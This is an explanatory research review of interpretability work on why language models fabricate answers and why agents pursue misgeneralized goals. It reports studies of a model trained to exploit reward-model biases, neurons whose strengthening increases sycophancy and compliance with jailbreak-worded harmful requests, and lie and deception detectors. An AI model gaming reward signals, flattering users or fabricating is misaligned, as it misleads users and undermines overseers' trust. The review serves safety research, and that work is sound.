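Associated errors were a minority overall but were more common for famous subjects. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most viewed subjects, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up nearly 30% of all errors. An internal warning based on unfamiliar names would therefore be least useful for the subjects people probably ask about most.

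### The balance between answering and abstaining

The experiments on names don't measure how strongly a model leans towards answering when a question has no answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, did so by examining the scores a model gives to possible first *tokens*, the words or pieces of words from which it builds its reply. They divided the model's vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Don't know", and all the others. The *commit–abstain margin* for a question x is

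Δ(x) = z_c − z_a

where z_c is the score of the highest-scoring answering token and z_a is the score of the highest-scoring abstaining token. If the margin is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. A language model's scores are logarithmic, so the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities is e^Δ. For one unanswerable question, a small Qwen model had a margin of 3.25, which made the best answering token about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one.

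The researchers tested ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights on three sets of questions. One set had no definite answers, another came with passages that sometimes lacked the answer, and the third was sometimes missing a necessary document. The sign of the margin matched what the model did next in 97.6% of cases. The margin also tended to be lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it separated the two with an average score of 0.81. But it was still zero or more for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, with models ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for the smallest Gemma.

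### Finding the components

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, from which the model calculates the final scores. The margin is therefore approximately a sum of contributions from individual components, such as attention heads and MLPs, the blocks that process the information at each position. Nguyen and colleagues worked with these larger components, while other researchers have looked for single neurons associated with hallucination.

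They gave every component a dial between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). Without changing the model's weights, they adjusted all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated this twice, once with an added pressure to turn every dial up and once with an added pressure to turn every dial down. Most dials moved whichever way they were pushed, so those components mattered little for the decision. They labelled a component *commitment-promoting* if it stayed on when the pressure was to turn it off, and *abstention-promoting* if it stayed off when the pressure was to turn it on.

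They call these components the commit–abstain circuit. It made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%. The commitment-promoting components tended to be in earlier layers. The running total moved towards answering for about the first 80% of the layers, whether the model eventually answered an unanswerable question or abstained. When the model abstained, the total then turned sharply towards abstaining. When the model answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little to reverse the decision.

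The dials sort components by how their contributions differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, not by which way they push overall, so Nguyen and colleagues checked the labels by strengthening each group. When they made the abstention-promoting components up to three times as strong, models answered fewer unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but also abstained on more answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). Strengthening the commitment-promoting components had the opposite effect on both rates.

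When Nguyen and colleagues made a component at least ten times as strong, its output outweighed most of what earlier layers had contributed. Components that promote commitment could then almost eliminate needless abstention, but components that promote abstention could not eliminate unsupported answers, even at a thousand times their normal strength. The researchers take this as evidence that the signal to abstain is inherently weaker, in addition to arriving late.

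Removing the commitment-promoting components mostly switched decisions from abstaining to answering, even though these components push models to answer. Their removal also made the margin much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The components therefore also carry much of the information about whether the model should answer.

### A better abstention policy

A model's margin combines all these contributions into one number, which may hide useful differences between them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to predict when the model should abstain, using the individual contributions of 16 to 64 circuit components and some summary statistics. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. A network trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit did no better than the margin. The best existing method they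 tested, which uses the model's full internal activity, averaged about 79%.

The policy also did better than the margin on two sets of questions it had not been trained on, in all ten models and in two larger ones with 27 and 35 billion weights. The average gain on these questions was smaller, at 6.9 percentage points.

Most of the improvement came from the model answering more of the answerable questions. The rate of needless abstention fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The published accuracy figures imply that the rate of answering unanswerable questions fell much less, from about 30% to about 25%. A developer could reduce fabrication further by setting a stricter threshold, but the model would then needlessly abstain more often.

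Nguyen and colleagues describe fabrication as a failure of control rather than knowledge, because the models show signs of detecting that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway. *LLM hallucinations an internal tug of war*, a LessWrong post about an older Llama model, similarly calls hallucination a policy failure. But Nguyen and colleagues' circuit study covers only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to questions that have answers, such as when someone's birthday is. A model may more easily detect that a question is unanswerable than that it lacks the answer itself, especially if the question's wording gives a clue.

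### Refusal and confabulation in small models

A probe that predicts a model's behaviour from its internal activity may only be detecting features of the question, such as a recent date. To test for this, Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared each probe with classifiers that saw only the question's wording, length, subject and other external details. Kazei counted only the probe's advantage over the best of these classifiers as evidence about the model.

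The study used 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. They covered well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and events after the training data ended. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights answered 30% correctly, refused 19% and gave wrong answers to 51%. All 147 refusals were on questions about later events. The model refused none of the obscure questions and got about two thirds of them wrong, including one about who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars. It seems to have refused in response to dates rather than gaps in its own knowledge.

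Even so, a probe could predict from Qwen's activity before its first word whether Qwen would refuse or give a wrong answer. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best external classifier. Its advantage was 16.3 points for a small Gemma model, but only 2.2 points for a small Llama model, which was within the margin of error. Predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct was harder, and the probe's advantage was about 3 points at most.

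Kazei then tried to turn wrong answers into refusals. Pushing Qwen's internal activity in a "refusal" direction made every reply open like a refusal, typically with the word "As", but only about a third continued as one. The rest went on to answer the question. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its internal activity, worked equally well. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into fabrications but left correct answers unchanged. The direction seems to control how the reply begins without changing the model's stored information.

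The search found no concentrated feature for fabrication in Qwen. Kazei suggests that the model fabricates by answering in its ordinary way without the fact it needs. This fits Haiku's behaviour outside the chat format, where it gave Batkin a sport as if completing any other sentence. If fabrication has no mechanism of its own, researchers are more likely to find a mechanism that prevents it than one dedicated to producing it.

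The three models differed considerably. On two standard sets of trivia questions, the Llama probe predicted correctness 21 to 25 points better than the external classifiers, a much larger advantage than Qwen's. A larger Qwen model did not close the gap. Kazei notes that Llama's developers had trained it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, while the published reports on Qwen and Gemma describe no such step. This training may have strengthened the signal, but the study did not test that directly.

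### Do models know they are guessing?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that models know their fabrications are probably wrong. As evidence, he says models activate features related to deception while hallucinating and so fail a kind of lie detector test. He considered calling fabrications lies but decided against it because the model has no better answer to hide.

This evidence likely comes from *Representation Engineering* (2023). An earlier post on the blog, *The Road To Honest AI*, cites that paper and reports that an internal pattern representing honesty goes down whenever models hallucinate. The researchers found the pattern by instructing a model to be honest or dishonest and comparing its internal activity. They could use it to identify, with over 90% accuracy, which instruction the model had received in new examples. They then turned it into a lie detector and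 remarked that it also picked up hallucinations. But they didn't report how often it did so and left a comprehensive evaluation to future research, so Alexander's "whenever" is a stronger claim than the paper makes.

The detector also reacted to things other than lies, such as the model discussing the consequences of lying. When the model played a student who had to report a D-minus to a teacher, it told the truth, but the detector still reacted slightly. The model had given D a probability of 39.8% and C a probability of 37.3%, which the researchers interpreted as a potential for dishonesty. These probabilities could also mean that the detector responds to uncertainty, which would explain why it reacts to hallucinations that involve no deception.

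Later work gives further reason for caution about lie detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight existing probes for truth, deception and lying, and each failed at least one of three tests for misleading correlations. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect their own lies. The models scored 0.95 on the types of lie they were trained on but only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, apparently because they had learned the surface form of each situation. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to evaluate such detectors, because they can't confidently label a model's statements as deceptive or honest.

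Many fabrications also don't meet the definition of lying in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), which counts a false answer as a lie only if the speaker knows the right one. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) studied a case that meets this condition by telling a Llama model to lie about the capital of Australia. The model partly formed the false answer in its middle layers, while processing the formatting markers just before its reply. Haiku, by contrast, had no true answer about Michael Batkin to replace with a false one.

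Alexander's weaker claim is that models know they are guessing, which doesn't require them to know the right answer. The feature for undisclosed information and the commit–abstain margin both support this to some extent, since they show that a model's activity often differs when it is likely to be wrong. But a model may be unable to use this information when asked. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew various names, and it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may also be unable to inspect why it chose an answer, so it makes up a plausible reason without concealing anything. For associated errors, such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago, there is little sign that the model has any internal warning.

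This difference affects whether fabrication counts as a failure of capability. Cheang and colleagues came close to testing Shah and colleagues' condition that a little further training would bring out the ability. They trained models to refuse questions the models had answered wrongly while still answering those they had answered correctly. The models learned to refuse 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones. When a model invents a birthplace for a stranger, it often has an internal signal that it can't answer, but its tendency to answer is stronger, and training can change that. The signal is mostly missing when the model gets Obama's birthplace wrong, so that error is much closer to a failure of capability.

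## What happens inside an agent that pursues the wrong goal

Researchers can look inside a game-playing agent much as they look inside a language model. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. They wanted to know what goals the network has and how its internal activity represents them.

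### Cheese or corner

The network has 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese appeared at random within a 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right of each maze. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. Two other agents, whose training block was one or two squares wide, never went after cheese outside the 5 by 5 corner.

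Mini and colleagues looked for features of the maze that would predict which way the agent went. They used 5,239 runs in mazes with a *decision square*, the point where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and to the decision square, and the number of steps between the cheese and the decision square. The longer each distance was, the less likely the agent was to go for the cheese.

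An agent whose only goal was to reach the cheese quickly would respond to the number of steps, not the straight-line distance, since it can't walk through walls. Yet the straight-line distance from the decision square improved the predictions even when the model included the number of steps. Mini and colleagues suggest that cheese close by in the image activates the goal of pursuing it, though they are less certain about the influence of this distance than about that of the number of steps. They conclude that the network has at least two goals and that the maze affects which one it pursues. Predictions based on the three distances were still wrong for more than one maze in six.

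### Channels that track the cheese

The network's activity about halfway through consists of 128 *channels*, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of this activity and found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved with it.

To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the activity in all 11 with activity recorded in a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should change the agent's behavior only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry a little other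 information.

A second test gave weaker results. Across every open square in 30 mazes, the swap changed the probabilities of the agent's moves by an average of 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and 0.88% when it was in the same place. Swapping 11 randomly chosen channels instead changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. An average over all squares can hide large changes at the few where the agent has a real choice, so the two tests don't contradict each other.

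Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by setting just one of the 32,768 numbers, in one channel, to 5.5. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. The edit worked best for places near the agent's usual route to the top right. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Putting real cheese in the chosen place worked better still, which suggests that the network also represents the cheese's location in ways the researchers did not find.

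Mini and colleagues could change the agent's attraction to each target separately. They recorded the network's activity in the same maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from the network's activity as the agent moved. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese and often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference had no effect. Adding a similar pattern for the top-right corner drew the agent there more strongly, but subtracting it did not weaken the attraction.

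The network registers cheese outside the corner, and this information can change the agent's route, but it does not always do so. This is clearest in the edited runs, where the researchers put the signal in themselves and the agent still sometimes ignored the place it marked. When they copied in activity from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the agent did not go to that location either. Its failure to reach the cheese is therefore not just a failure to perceive it.

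### An agent that may not register the coin

The CoinRun agent may be different. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. They then put it on levels with the coin elsewhere and let it ask for help from an expert, a second agent that had trained on such levels. The first agent asked for help when it was uncertain, for example when none of its moves had a high probability.

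The agent rarely asked for help when it came to the coin in the middle of the level. It asked most often at the far wall, after it had run past the coin. Trinh and colleagues tried five measures of uncertainty based on the agent's move probabilities, and with each one the agent collected fewer coins than when it asked for help at random moments.

To find out why, they trained two programs on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. One took the screen as input, while the other took only the activity in the agent's second-to-last layer. The screen-based program called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The activity-based program called the expert less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and most of its calls came near ledges. Information about the coin would have helped this program, so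 Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's activity doesn't represent the coin at all.

This evidence comes from one layer near the network's output. Earlier layers might represent the coin even if it has no influence on the agent's moves, and Mini and colleagues found their cheese channels halfway through the maze network. The coin also had some influence on Langosco and colleagues' agent.

The training levels may explain the difference between the two games. The cheese's position varied within its 5 by 5 block, so a network that could locate it would reach it sooner. In CoinRun, an agent could collect every coin by running to the end, without distinguishing the coin from the background.

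### A language model in a grid world

A language-model agent usually gets its goal from a prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square in as few moves as possible. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide, and the model made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls.

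Some grids also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Without the door the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. In another layout, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed a useless key. The model collected that key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key present, compared with 76% without it.

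Arghal and colleagues suspect that GPT-OSS-20B has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may have strengthened the association by explaining how keys open doors. Langosco and colleagues' agent behaved similarly, collecting more keys than it could use. But it is unclear whether GPT-OSS-20B's training rewarded ignoring useless keys, so this may not be goal misgeneralization.

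The researchers then trained probes on the model's activity just before it began to reason about a move, to identify whether each square contained a wall, the goal, the agent or nothing. A small neural network used as a probe got up to 76% of squares right, compared with 39% for a simpler probe. The resulting map was blurred and often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but the best estimate of the goal's position was less than two steps off on average.

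Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Using activity from after the reasoning, it got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Using activity from before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The model's activity therefore contains a rough plan as well as a rough map.

### Mistaken belief or wrong goal?

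Suppose the goal is to the right and the model moves left. It might be pursuing something else, or it might misrepresent where the goal is. Arghal and colleagues used the decoded maps to separate these possibilities, checking whether each wrong move would have been optimal if the map were accurate. On average, 57.9% of wrong moves passed this check, ranging from 37% in mazes with the most walls to 88% in grids with few walls. They conclude that many apparent failures of goal-directedness come from inaccurate internal representations.

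The exact share is uncertain because the decoded map may not be what the model uses. Of the moves that were wrong according to the map, between 61% and 87% were right in the real grid, depending on its size. The real grid also explained the model's moves better than the map did, which suggests the probe lost information the model had. Some wrong moves would match a blurred map by chance, especially in open grids, where several moves can be optimal. When the researchers replaced activity in single layers with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place, the model's move did not change in any of 456 attempts. Only replacing the activity in all layers at once had an effect.

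The remaining wrong moves don't necessarily reveal a wrong goal either, because the model could have the right goal and an accurate map but plan badly.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) shows why beliefs matter to any claim about an agent's aims. Under its definition, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. His intentions depend on what he believes the fire will do. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have wanted to start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

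Since an AI system's beliefs are hard to examine, Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test of intention, in which the experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin directly in front of the CoinRun agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places does change its route, so it passes the test.

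Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test matches their belief-based definition if the agent does what is best for its own goal, however its environment changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change. An agent with false beliefs may not meet these conditions. For example, an agent that wanted the coin but recognized coins only next to the right-hand wall would also run past a coin in the middle.

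A mistake about the cheese's location probably doesn't explain why the maze agent passes the cheese. The network's activity contains that location, and changing the activity changes where the agent goes. If Trinh and colleagues are right that their CoinRun agent doesn't represent the coin, it is harder to tell whether that agent has the wrong goal or lacks the concept it would need for the right one.

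### A goal planted by training

The Anthropic researchers who traced Haiku's circuits also examined a language model whose goal they knew in advance, because their colleagues had planted it. The colleagues trained the model on invented documents about the biases of *reward models*, programs that score a language model's replies during training. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, for example, and to poems followed by an extra verse about the poem. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these biases. It then also exploited biases that this training had left out, including the one about poems, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

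A feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short chat prompts the researchers tried, whatever the subject. When they removed the chat format, it was active in only one of them. The goal had apparently become part of the model's role as an assistant. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability that the model would add an extra verse after one poem from about 48% to 12%.

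When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Training had taught it this bias directly, and most of the influence on the answer came from features that linked recipes straight to chocolate. The features for pleasing reward models contributed less, although suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". The model had therefore learned both a goal and a habit that led to the same behaviour. It would be hard to tell the two apart from behaviour alone, and the same is true of Mishra and colleagues' models that learned to choose option A.

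Training rewarded the model for exploiting the biases, so this is not a case of goal misgeneralization. The researchers also knew which goal to look for. The experiment shows that a language model's goal can have identifiable features that affect its behaviour, but a goal that arose by accident might be less concentrated and harder to find.

### Outweighed information

Both the maze agent and some language models that fabricate answers have relevant information that something stronger overrides. In Haiku, recognition of Karpathy's name overrode the default refusal, and in Nguyen and colleagues' models, the tendency to answer often overrode signs that a question was unanswerable. In the maze network, the corner can likewise influence the agent's path more than the cheese does. In all these cases, researchers could change the outcome by strengthening or weakening parts of the network's activity.

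The information is different, however. Fabricating models have a signal that they can't answer, while the maze network has the location of the cheese. If the first signal prevailed, Haiku would decline to answer but still couldn't name one of Karpathy's papers, whereas the mouse would get the cheese if the cheese signal prevailed. Hu and colleagues' questions about scientists are closer to the maze because the models had often learned the deciding fact, but that behavioural evidence can't show whether the fact was outweighed or never retrieved.

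Information can also be present without competing at all. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) tested OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot using camera images and written instructions. They used a version trained on ten tasks in one simulated scene and gave it prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". The robot carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs (79%) and stalled in the other 25. It completed ordinary tasks 78% of the time, so the prohibition made no detectable difference.

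A probe in an early layer perfectly distinguished instructions containing "not" from those containing a harmless word of similar length. But a second probe, which read the goal from the model's activity, gave similar results for an instruction and its negation. The word "not" had reached the network without changing the goal. This does not show that the model understood the prohibition and overrode it, because detecting a word is much easier than understanding it.

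Srivastava and Aqlan call the robot's behaviour a form of goal misgeneralization. None of the ten training instructions contained a negation, so "do the task named in the instruction" and "do what the instruction says" fitted them equally well. However, the robot may not meet Shah and colleagues' condition of being capable of the intended behaviour, because it never showed that it could follow a prohibition.

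The goal did affect the robot's actions. Srivastava and Aqlan made the robot carry out a different task in 12 of 18 runs by changing activity at the words of the instruction in layer 8. Similar fixed changes in layers 12 to 20 never worked, because by then the information had moved elsewhere in the network. At layer 24, they could redirect the robot in 15 of 18 runs, but only by replacing activity at every step in which the model produced part of an action. A researcher who looked for the goal in only one place could therefore easily miss it.

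### Is there a signal for doubt about the goal?

A language model can have an internal signal that it can't answer a question. A close counterpart in an agent would be a signal that it is unsure which goal is right, but no one appears to have found one. The CoinRun agent showed little uncertainty at the misplaced coin. OpenVLA also showed little uncertainty when it broke a prohibition, since a detector based on how evenly the model spread its probability over possible actions flagged only 21% of those runs. The blurred maps in GPT-OSS-20B may reflect uncertainty about where the agent and the goal are, but not about whether reaching the goal is the right aim.

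The nearest finding concerns ambiguous questions. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) compared clear questions with ones that lacked a necessary detail, such as a time or place. In three chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights, probes identified the ambiguous questions with 91% to 97% accuracy. A few neurons, sometimes only one, carried most of the signal. Changing these neurons' activity could make a model ask for clarification or decline to answer.

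This signal that the user's meaning is unclear comes from the wording of the question. The CoinRun agent gets no such signal, because its levels look complete and the ambiguity is in its training history.

Other researchers have added external measures of uncertainty about goals. The method in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) compares an agent's likely next actions under different interpretations of the user's goal. If the interpretations lead to different actions, the agent should ask the user. If its next action is still uncertain once the goal is clear, it should gather more information about the world. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simpler approach, which prompts the agent to rate its uncertainty about the request separately from its confidence in its next action.

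Both methods deal with unclear requests rather than goals learned in training. To apply the first to CoinRun, someone would have to list "get the coin" and "reach the wall" as possible goals, and a designer who had thought of that could have moved the coin during training instead.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on agents that generate targets and then plan how to reach them, argues that reducing hallucinated targets would also reduce goal misgeneralization. Its agents have a component that can reject bad targets by estimating whether they are feasible. But the wall in CoinRun is a feasible target, so this estimate would give no reason to reject it.

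Differences in training may explain why researchers have found internal signals of missing knowledge but not of uncertainty about goals. A language model predicts text better if it distinguishes names it knows from names it doesn't, so pretraining encourages that distinction. Nothing in the CoinRun agent's training encouraged it to distinguish pursuing the coin from pursuing the wall. But researchers have looked inside very few agents with misgeneralized goals, and an agent might develop a signal of uncertainty about its goal if its training tasks rewarded identifying the right one.

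## Searches for components that serve both failures

No one appears to have looked for a component behind both failures in a single model that invents facts and pursues a misgeneralized goal. The maze agent with its cheese-tracking channels makes no statements, and Nguyen and colleagues studied their commit–abstain circuit only in models answering questions. In the closest work, researchers look for parts of a language model that affect both false answers and another unwanted behaviour, such as flattery or malicious advice.

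### Neurons that predict false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched six open models for single neurons associated with fabrication. They asked each model a large set of trivia questions, ten times each. To exclude questions where the result depended on luck, they kept 1,000 that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining to answer.

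They then measured how much each neuron contributed to the words that contained the answer. The contribution of neuron j is

‖h_j‖ / ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the size of the output of the neuron's block and ‖h_j‖ is the size of the part that comes from neuron j alone. From these contributions, they trained a classifier to predict whether an answer was false. It multiplies each contribution by a weight and adds up the results. A penalty on large weights pushes most of them to exactly zero during training. Gao and colleagues called the neurons that kept a positive weight *H-neurons*. Depending on the model, these made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, well under 0.1%.

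To find out whether the neurons indicate fabrication in general, the researchers also tested the classifiers on questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes a medicine called "volor pri octacap". For comparison, they trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows each classifier's accuracy. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Trivia, H-neurons | Trivia, random neurons | Invented things, H-neurons | Invented things, random neurons |
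|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0% | 61.1% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

Gao and colleagues describe the neurons as robust across all these settings, but the smaller Llama model is an exception. Its H-neurons did worse on invented things than both random neurons and guessing, so whatever they pick up in its wrong answers about real subjects doesn't extend to made-up ones. In Mistral 7B, random neurons were right 81% of the time on invented things, which suggests that much of the information is spread widely through the network.

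### Over-compliance as a rival explanation

Gao and colleagues next multiplied the H-neurons' activity by a number between 0 and 3 while the models ran. They measured the effect with four tests. The first used questions with a false premise, such as that cats have feathers. The second used questions about a passage containing false claims, for example about Marie Curie. In the third, the user challenged a correct answer by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The fourth used harmful requests worded to get around safety training.

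Strengthening the neurons generally made the models more likely to accept the premise, follow the passage, abandon the correct answer and help with the harmful request. Raising the multiplier by 1 increased the rates of these behaviors by a modest average of about 3 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The effects were also uneven, and in the smallest Gemma model sycophancy rose and then fell as the neurons became stronger.

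The researchers think H-neurons promote *over-compliance* rather than store errors. Over-compliance is a tendency to satisfy a request even at the expense of truth or safety. On this account, a model invents a birthday to comply with a request for one.

Over-compliance competes with the idea that fabrication is confident extrapolation. If extrapolation were the cause, failures should become more common as questions become less familiar, whereas over-compliance should cause more failures as the pressure to satisfy the user grows, even on familiar questions. The third test favours over-compliance, because the model had just answered the question correctly and the only change was the user's doubt. GPT-5-mini's behaviour on SimpleQA also fits over-compliance, since a single instruction about scoring made it answer questions it had previously declined.

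Over-compliance could also be described as a proxy goal, because "give users what they ask for" and "be helpful and honest" would often earn the same approval in training. But the people or programs scoring the answers may have preferred agreeable ones, which would rule out goal misgeneralization. The account also doesn't obviously apply to the CoinRun agent, which has nobody to comply with.

Gao and colleagues' own results on base models raise a further difficulty. The classifiers they had trained on chat models also predicted false answers in the corresponding base models, and chat training had changed the H-neurons less than most other neurons. The researchers therefore trace the H-neurons to pretraining. But a base model has not been trained to please users, so the neurons may instead promote producing an answer of the expected kind, which would look like compliance in a conversation.

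The behavioural tests also have weaknesses. In the test with false passages, the prompt includes an instruction to answer from the passage, so following the passage is arguably correct. Gao and colleagues compared how well H-neurons and random neurons detect false answers, but describe no such comparison for the four behavioural tests. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from these particular neurons and how much from disturbing the network.

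### A second look at the neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in the small Gemma 3 model and a medical version of it, and again found neurons that predicted false answers. In the ordinary model, they used between four and nine of the 348,160 neurons to separate false answers from true ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the neurons scored 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine.

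Changing the neurons' activity had little effect. When Cavus and colleagues switched off the nine neurons selected on trivia, Gemma's accuracy fell 2.4 points, from 49.6% to 47.2%. In the medical model, the drop was 0.9 points. They report that switching off random neurons in the same layers did not reproduce these drops, which they take as confirmation that the selected neurons influence behaviour.

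However, switching off the neurons lowered accuracy, which counts against that conclusion. If the neurons cause false answers, switching them off should not make the model less accurate. One possible reason is that the scoring counted refusals as wrong, so a model that declined to answer more often would lose accuracy even if it fabricated less. Another is that switching off the neurons slightly damaged the model's general ability. Doubling their activity also lowered accuracy a little, which fits this second explanation. Cavus and colleagues did not test general ability, and they call doing so the most important follow-up.

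They also found that most of the selected neurons have close substitutes. Across the three sets of questions, the activity of 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated strongly (above 0.7) with that of at least one neuron the classifier had not selected. The substitutes were left out because the penalty on weights pushes the classifier to use one of several similar neurons and ignore the others, and the choice is close to arbitrary. When the researchers repeated the selection on resampled data, the resulting sets of neurons overlapped by only 45% to 69% on average.

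No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions, and the biomedical and search-engine selections shared none. Yet the classifier trained on trivia scored 0.87 on the biomedical questions. The information about false answers therefore carries over across subjects, but it belongs to a broad pattern of activity that a classifier can detect from many different neurons.

Cavus and colleagues did not repeat the tests of false premises, sycophancy and harmful requests, so the evidence that the same neurons contribute to several failures still comes only from Gao and colleagues.

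### Directions for fabrication, flattery and malice

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic took a different approach in 2025, looking for directions in a model's overall activity instead of individual neurons. They called these directions *persona vectors*. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the procedure. For each trait, the researchers write five pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair telling the model to show the trait and the other telling it not to. The model answers 20 questions under each instruction, which gives 200 replies. At a chosen layer, the persona vector is

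v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it)

Adding a multiple of v to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. Three of the traits are evil (malicious behaviour), sycophancy and hallucination. The hallucination vector comes from a model that was told to make things up, rather than one that guesses because it lacks a fact, so the vector may partly represent obeying the instruction.

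Vectors for different traits are distinct, at least where researchers have followed their development. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from 17 saved stages of the open model OLMo 3. Usable vectors first appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, and those for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour already pointed in different directions. Each trait also developed at its own pace, with the evil vector reaching its full effect early and the humour vector barely emerging by the end. The study did not include hallucination.

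Izawa and colleagues included hallucination among the six traits they studied. In a Qwen model and a Llama model, three attention heads in one layer contributed strongly to the vectors for all six. Strengthening the vectors at these heads alone was enough to bring out the traits. But three of the traits were humour, passion and helplessness, which are not failures of truthfulness or of goals. The researchers call the components "style modulation heads" because they affect the manner of a reply but have little effect on its facts. In the Qwen model, hallucination was easiest to strengthen one layer earlier than the other traits.

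*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports a similar result. It compared persona vectors with a large dictionary of features and found that one feature, for elaborate philosophical or dramatic prose, was among the ten closest to both the evil and the hallucination vectors. This feature may represent role-play in general. No single feature closely matched either vector, and the highest similarity for any trait was 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match. So the overlap between fabrication and malice in these studies seems to be mostly the ability to role-play.

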